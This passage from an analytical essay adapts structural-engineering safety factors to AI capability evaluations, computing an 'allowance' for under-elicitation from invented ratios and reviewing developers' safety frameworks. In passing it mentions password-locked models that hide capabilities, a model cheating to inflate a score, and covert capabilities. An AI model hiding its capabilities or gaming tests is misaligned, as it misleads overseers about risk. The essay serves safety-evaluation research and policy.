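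Later work has mostly used the idea without measuring the gains again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agrees that enhancements after training can improve models significantly at low cost, but says that many kinds of algorithmic progress are hard to measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) turns the gains into an annual rate. It multiplies growth in physical training compute, about 4 to 5 times a year, by a threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency, for total growth of more than 10 times a year. Post-training enhancements contribute another factor of about 3 a year, which raises the total to more than 30.

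The ARC-AGI-3 results do not convert easily into this unit. The conversion would require scores from similar models trained with different amounts of compute, all tested in the same harness. Also, a score of 100% gives only a minimum for the gain.

If the factor of 3 applied fully to an existing model, then after two years of new methods the model would perform as though it had been trained with nine times the compute. On the invented test that gains 20 points for each tenfold increase, its score would rise by 19 points. The true figure for an old model is probably lower, because some of the new methods work only with newer models or require extensive training. But many people besides the developer can afford to try these enhancements, and Davidson and colleagues warn that this may make them difficult to govern. A score from the day of release can therefore become too low even if the testers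 used the best elicitation available at the time.

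## Could the same method set an allowance for AI tests?

Several AI developers have described capability thresholds they consider dangerous, such as being able to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, and they test whether their models have reached them. If the tests understate what a model can do, a model over a threshold can pass. A structural engineer would multiply the test result by a factor to allow for this. AI developers can do the same only if someone can derive the factor from data.

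### The parallel with γSd

With an allowance, the developer's check would be

γ × measured capability ≤ danger threshold

A rule that a model's capability must not exceed a threshold has the same form as Ed ≤ Rd, with the capability in place of the load effect and the threshold in place of the resistance.

| Structure | AI test |
|---|---|
| Calculated load effect | Capability found at the assessment |
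| True load effect | Best capability that anyone later elicits |
| θ, true value / calculated value | Later capability / capability at the assessment |
| Resistance | Danger threshold |
| γSd | Allowance for under-elicitation |

The allowance therefore corresponds to γSd, which raises a calculated load effect, rather than γRd, which lowers a calculated strength. The average error affects the two factors in opposite ways. If beams typically carry 1.41 times their predicted load, γRd can be lower, but if models typically turn out to be 1.41 times as capable as their tests indicated, the allowance has to be higher. With that average, a standard deviation of 0.23 in the logarithms, α of 0.8 and β of 3.8, the load formula gives 2.8. Using the resistance formula by mistake would give 1.4.

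Two other risks would need their own factors. The threshold may be too high, so that models become dangerous before they reach it. This is an error on the resistance side, like the one γRd covers. Capability may also grow before the next assessment. This is more like a load that turns out heavier than expected, which γf covers.

### Five invented ratios

Suppose a developer measures a model's capability as the length of task it can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The developer finds that the best results anyone later got from five earlier models were 1.2, 1.5, 1.1, 2.0 and 1.4 times the original measurements.

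The logarithms of these ratios have a mean of 0.343 and a standard deviation of 0.231. If the ratios are lognormal, the estimated median is exp(0.343), or 1.41. The allowance for the next model is

γ = exp(0.343 + k × 0.231)

where k is the fractile factor from Annex D of EN 1990, which depends on the number of tests and on how rarely the true value should exceed the allowance. For five tests, k is 2.33 at the 5% level and 7.85 at the level for structural design. The allowance is 2.4 in the first case and 8.6 in the second.

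If the danger threshold is 40 hours and a new model scores 10 hours, an allowance of 2.4 raises the result to 24 hours and the model passes. An allowance of 8.6 raises it to 86 hours and the model fails.

The design-level factor of 7.85 is for resistance, where α is 0.8. For load effects α is 0.7, and the same Student's t formula gives a k of about 5.4. If under-elicitation were a secondary uncertainty, α would be 0.28. The last column of this table shows the allowance for a developer with unlimited data and the same median and scatter.

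| Target | Chance of exceeding the allowance | Allowance from five ratios | Allowance from unlimited ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary load effect, α = 0.28 | 14% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Characteristic value | 5% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Main load effect, α = 0.7 | 0.4% | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Main resistance, α = 0.8 | 0.1% | 8.6 | 2.8 |

The choice of target matters much more with five ratios than it would with unlimited data, when the allowance would stay between 1.8 and 2.8 whichever target was chosen. Five models can give a rough idea of what happens once in 20 cases but almost no idea of what happens once in 1,000, and most of the 8.6 allowance covers this ignorance. Five more ratios with the same median and scatter would reduce the allowance to 4.0.

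A single ratio also has a large effect when there are so few. If the developer left out the 2.0 as an unusual case, the allowance at the 5% level would fall from 2.4 to 1.9, which would be too small for the model that had the 2.0.

More data would not settle which target is right. At the 5% level, a developer that assessed 20 models should expect one to exceed its allowance, which may be tolerable if few of the 20 are near the threshold. Decades of accepted buildings support the Eurocode target of 3.8, but AI developers have no comparable record. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The second-generation Eurocodes use a β of 4.3 for higher consequences, which would raise the load-effect allowance from 4.9 to 7.6.

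### A true value and a scale

The calculation assumes that the developer can observe the true value. Engineers can observe a beam's failure load by breaking the beam, and no later work will raise that figure. The best result from an AI model is only a lower limit on its capability, and it can keep rising for as long as people work with the model. Ratios for a model released two years ago and one released two months ago are therefore not comparable. Researchers do know the true capability of a password-locked model, but they chose the size of the gap themselves, so those experiments can't supply the ratios either.

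The true value could be measured if it were defined more narrowly, for example as the best result that an independent team reaches within a year of the assessment on a stated budget. The allowance would then cover what such a team can do in a year, and the budget would have to match that of the people the developer is worried about.

The lognormal distribution also fits imperfectly. A later team can always reuse the original setup, so a ratio should fall below 1 only if the original score was too high, for example because the model cheated. Yet the distribution fitted to the five ratios puts about 7% of models below 1. A distribution that started at 1 could have a different upper tail and therefore give a different allowance.

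Ratios also need a suitable scale. Task length qualifies because zero means no capability and 20 hours is twice 10 hours in any unit. Percentage scores don't qualify because they cannot exceed 100%, and an allowance of 2.4 would turn a score of 50% into 120%. It is also unclear which ratio to use. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with a different harness. The score grew by a factor of 1.6, while the points the model missed shrank by a factor of 27. Either factor could serve as the ratio, and they would lead to very different allowances.

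The method needs a danger threshold in the same unit as the test result, and most thresholds are in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. The policy gives no task length, so 10 hours times 2.4 can't be compared with the threshold. Part of its threshold for automated research is numerical, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. But Anthropic would judge that by observing or forecasting progress, which is a different problem from getting a model's best performance in a test.

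Even with task lengths on both sides, one allowance may not suit every model. A harness that loses a model's notes might hardly affect a ten-minute task but ruin a ten-hour one. The ratio would then grow with task length, and an average taken mostly from weaker models would be too low for the strongest. Similarly, the Eurocode formula for beams with stirrups looks safe on average but overestimates the strength of the most heavily reinforced beams. Researchers could check for such a trend by plotting the ratios against measured task length, although five points would reveal only a very strong one.

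### Which models belong together?

In structural reliability, the scatter of θ applies only to a defined population. Concrete beams have changed slowly enough for engineers to learn from decades-old tests, but AI models and the methods for testing them change within months.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy web page that its 2024 compliance review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began to track such gaps. A ratio from one of those evaluations would partly reflect a fault the company has since tried to correct, so it could make the allowance too large for current tests. Old ratios can also be too small if newer models gain more from good tools than older models did.

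Developers could use only ratios from the last generation or two, but they would have very few. As a compromise, they could use the Bayesian methods that engineers use when tests are scarce. Older ratios would count as a small number of imaginary tests, and their influence would fade as developers collected new ratios.

The ratios should also be independent of each other. Five models from one company have probably been through the same harness, with the same testers and the same blind spots. If one later discovery raises the scores of all five, the developer has learned about one mistake, not five. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating their average, the five ratios are then worth only

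5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7

independent ones. They also tend to resemble each other, so their scatter would understate the true scatter by about 30%. EN 1990 gives no design factor for three tests or fewer unless the scatter is already known.

Pooling ratios from different companies would help with both problems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. If ten of them supplied one ratio each, and the scatter stayed the same, the allowance would be 4.0 instead of 8.6. The ratios would still not be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and learn of new ones at about the same time.

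### Beyond the longest task

Engineers are supposed to stay within the tested range. An AI developer most needs the allowance for a new AI model stronger than any in its records, and such a model is almost by definition outside that range.

AI models can also become too good for a test to measure further improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, explains that the Opus 4.6 model had saturated most of the company's autonomy evaluations in this way. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could automate research. In its August report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

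If the longest task in a test takes a skilled person 20 hours and the model completes nearly all the tasks, the result is "at least 20 hours". Multiplying that by 2.4 gives "at least 48 hours", which still sets no upper limit on what the model can do. Longer tasks would extend the range, but someone has to write them, and skilled people have to spend days completing them to establish how long they take.

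Acting earlier would take fewer resources. A developer whose tests work well up to 20 hours could introduce its safeguards when a model measures 8 hours. With an allowance of 2.4, the estimated capability would then be about 19 hours, still within the range of the tests. Another option is to adopt safeguards that work even if the measurement is inaccurate, much as a minimum amount of stirrups protects a thick slab even if the shear formula is wrong. Both options use resources on unnecessary safeguards if the model turns out to be harmless.

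### What developers' frameworks contain

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all acknowledge in their safety frameworks that tests can miss capabilities, but none has a numerical allowance for this.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came close to setting such an allowance. It included a 6× buffer and a rule that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation. The buffer allowed for growth, keeping a distance between current models and the next threshold as training scaled up. In October 2024 the company replaced both figures with general requirements. Testers had to match the efforts that potential adversaries might make, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The company's explanation, retained in the version 3.4 changelog, is that evaluation methods were too immature to determine with confidence how large the buffer should be.

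The 6× buffer had caused practical trouble before it disappeared. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish it and used "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on argument. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry call for developers to make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" as a limitation, but that warning doesn't include an estimate of how much stronger.

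Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) does have a "safety buffer". Its "alert thresholds" are "marginally earlier" than the capability levels the company considers critical. The buffer allows for a model's capabilities growing to a critical level before the next full assessment, but the framework gives no figure for it. In its first framework, from 2024, the company at least set a testing interval, aiming to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

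Version 3.1 addresses under-elicitation separately. Google DeepMind warns that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations need "conservatism". It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into that than it does. It can also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work. The distinction is sensible, because a company that already uses a model as intensively as it can should have a smaller elicitation gap. But the framework does not define how conservative the other evaluations should be. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the changes but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

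According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, OpenAI regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. That is the reason for having an allowance, but the framework does not quantify it.

In practice, OpenAI has used a standard of doubt. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

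"Cannot rule out" works like a margin because it applies before the evidence is conclusive, and in this case it came 25 days earlier. But one success does not show how often the standard would miss a dangerous model, and how much doubt is enough depends on who is judging. OpenAI may also change its approach. In mid-August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

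No developer has derived a margin from how far its past tests fell short. The figures that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once published concerned growth and testing effort. The changelog that records the removal of the 6× and the 1% gives no calculation for either figure.

### A number or a better test?

A developer that compares a raw test result with a threshold is already using an allowance of 1.0. That value is hard to defend when developers describe their results as lower bounds. Almost any collection of later results would support a higher value, even if nobody could agree on how much higher.

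Developers have a commercial interest in finding that a model is safe to release, and an allowance published in advance would be harder to adjust to suit that interest. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. It adds that outside tests sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own. A stated allowance would provide part of that explanation, and outside tests could show that it was too low. It would also help regulators, because an inspector can check whether a company multiplied its result by 2.4 much more easily than whether it was conservative. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

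The objections are serious, though. The same five ratios support an allowance anywhere from 1.9 to 8.6, so a company could choose the figure that lets its model pass. It could also cancel the allowance by raising the danger threshold, as the Eurocode committee appears to have cancelled the concrete factor by adjusting the coefficient in its shear formula. Every high ratio would raise the allowance, so a company could lower its allowance by no longer investigating its old models. Outside teams would therefore have to do at least some of the later testing.

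Multiplication also cannot correct a measured capability of zero. If a model fails every task of a certain kind because the testers never gave it the right tool, multiplying its score by 8.6 still gives zero. Similarly, a larger margin against steady wind would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed because the wind made it oscillate.

An allowance that is too large brings in safeguards before they are needed. If measured task length doubled every four months, an allowance of 2.4 would bring safeguards forward by about five months, and one of 8.6 by about a year. Those safeguards can be expensive. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

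Better elicitation reduces the error instead of just allowing for it. In the password-lock experiments, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full hidden capability. A stronger test also shows what the model can do, which a multiplier cannot. For a developer with weak tests, improving them is clearly a better use of effort than collecting statistics on how weak they were. But testers can't use methods that nobody has invented yet, so even excellent elicitation leaves some error that somebody has to allow for, by a number or by judgement.

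The British rules for foundation piles lower the model factor from 1.4 to 1.2 after a full trial loading. An AI framework could combine the two in a similar way, and give developers a reason to test well, by requiring a large allowance for tests that used only prompts and a smaller one where the testers had also fine-tuned the model, given it the tools available to customers and let an outside team try to beat the result.

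Both allowances would have to start as expert judgement, as many of the Eurocode factors did. Developers could then replace judgement with data by retesting each model a year after its assessment and publishing the ratio of the two results.
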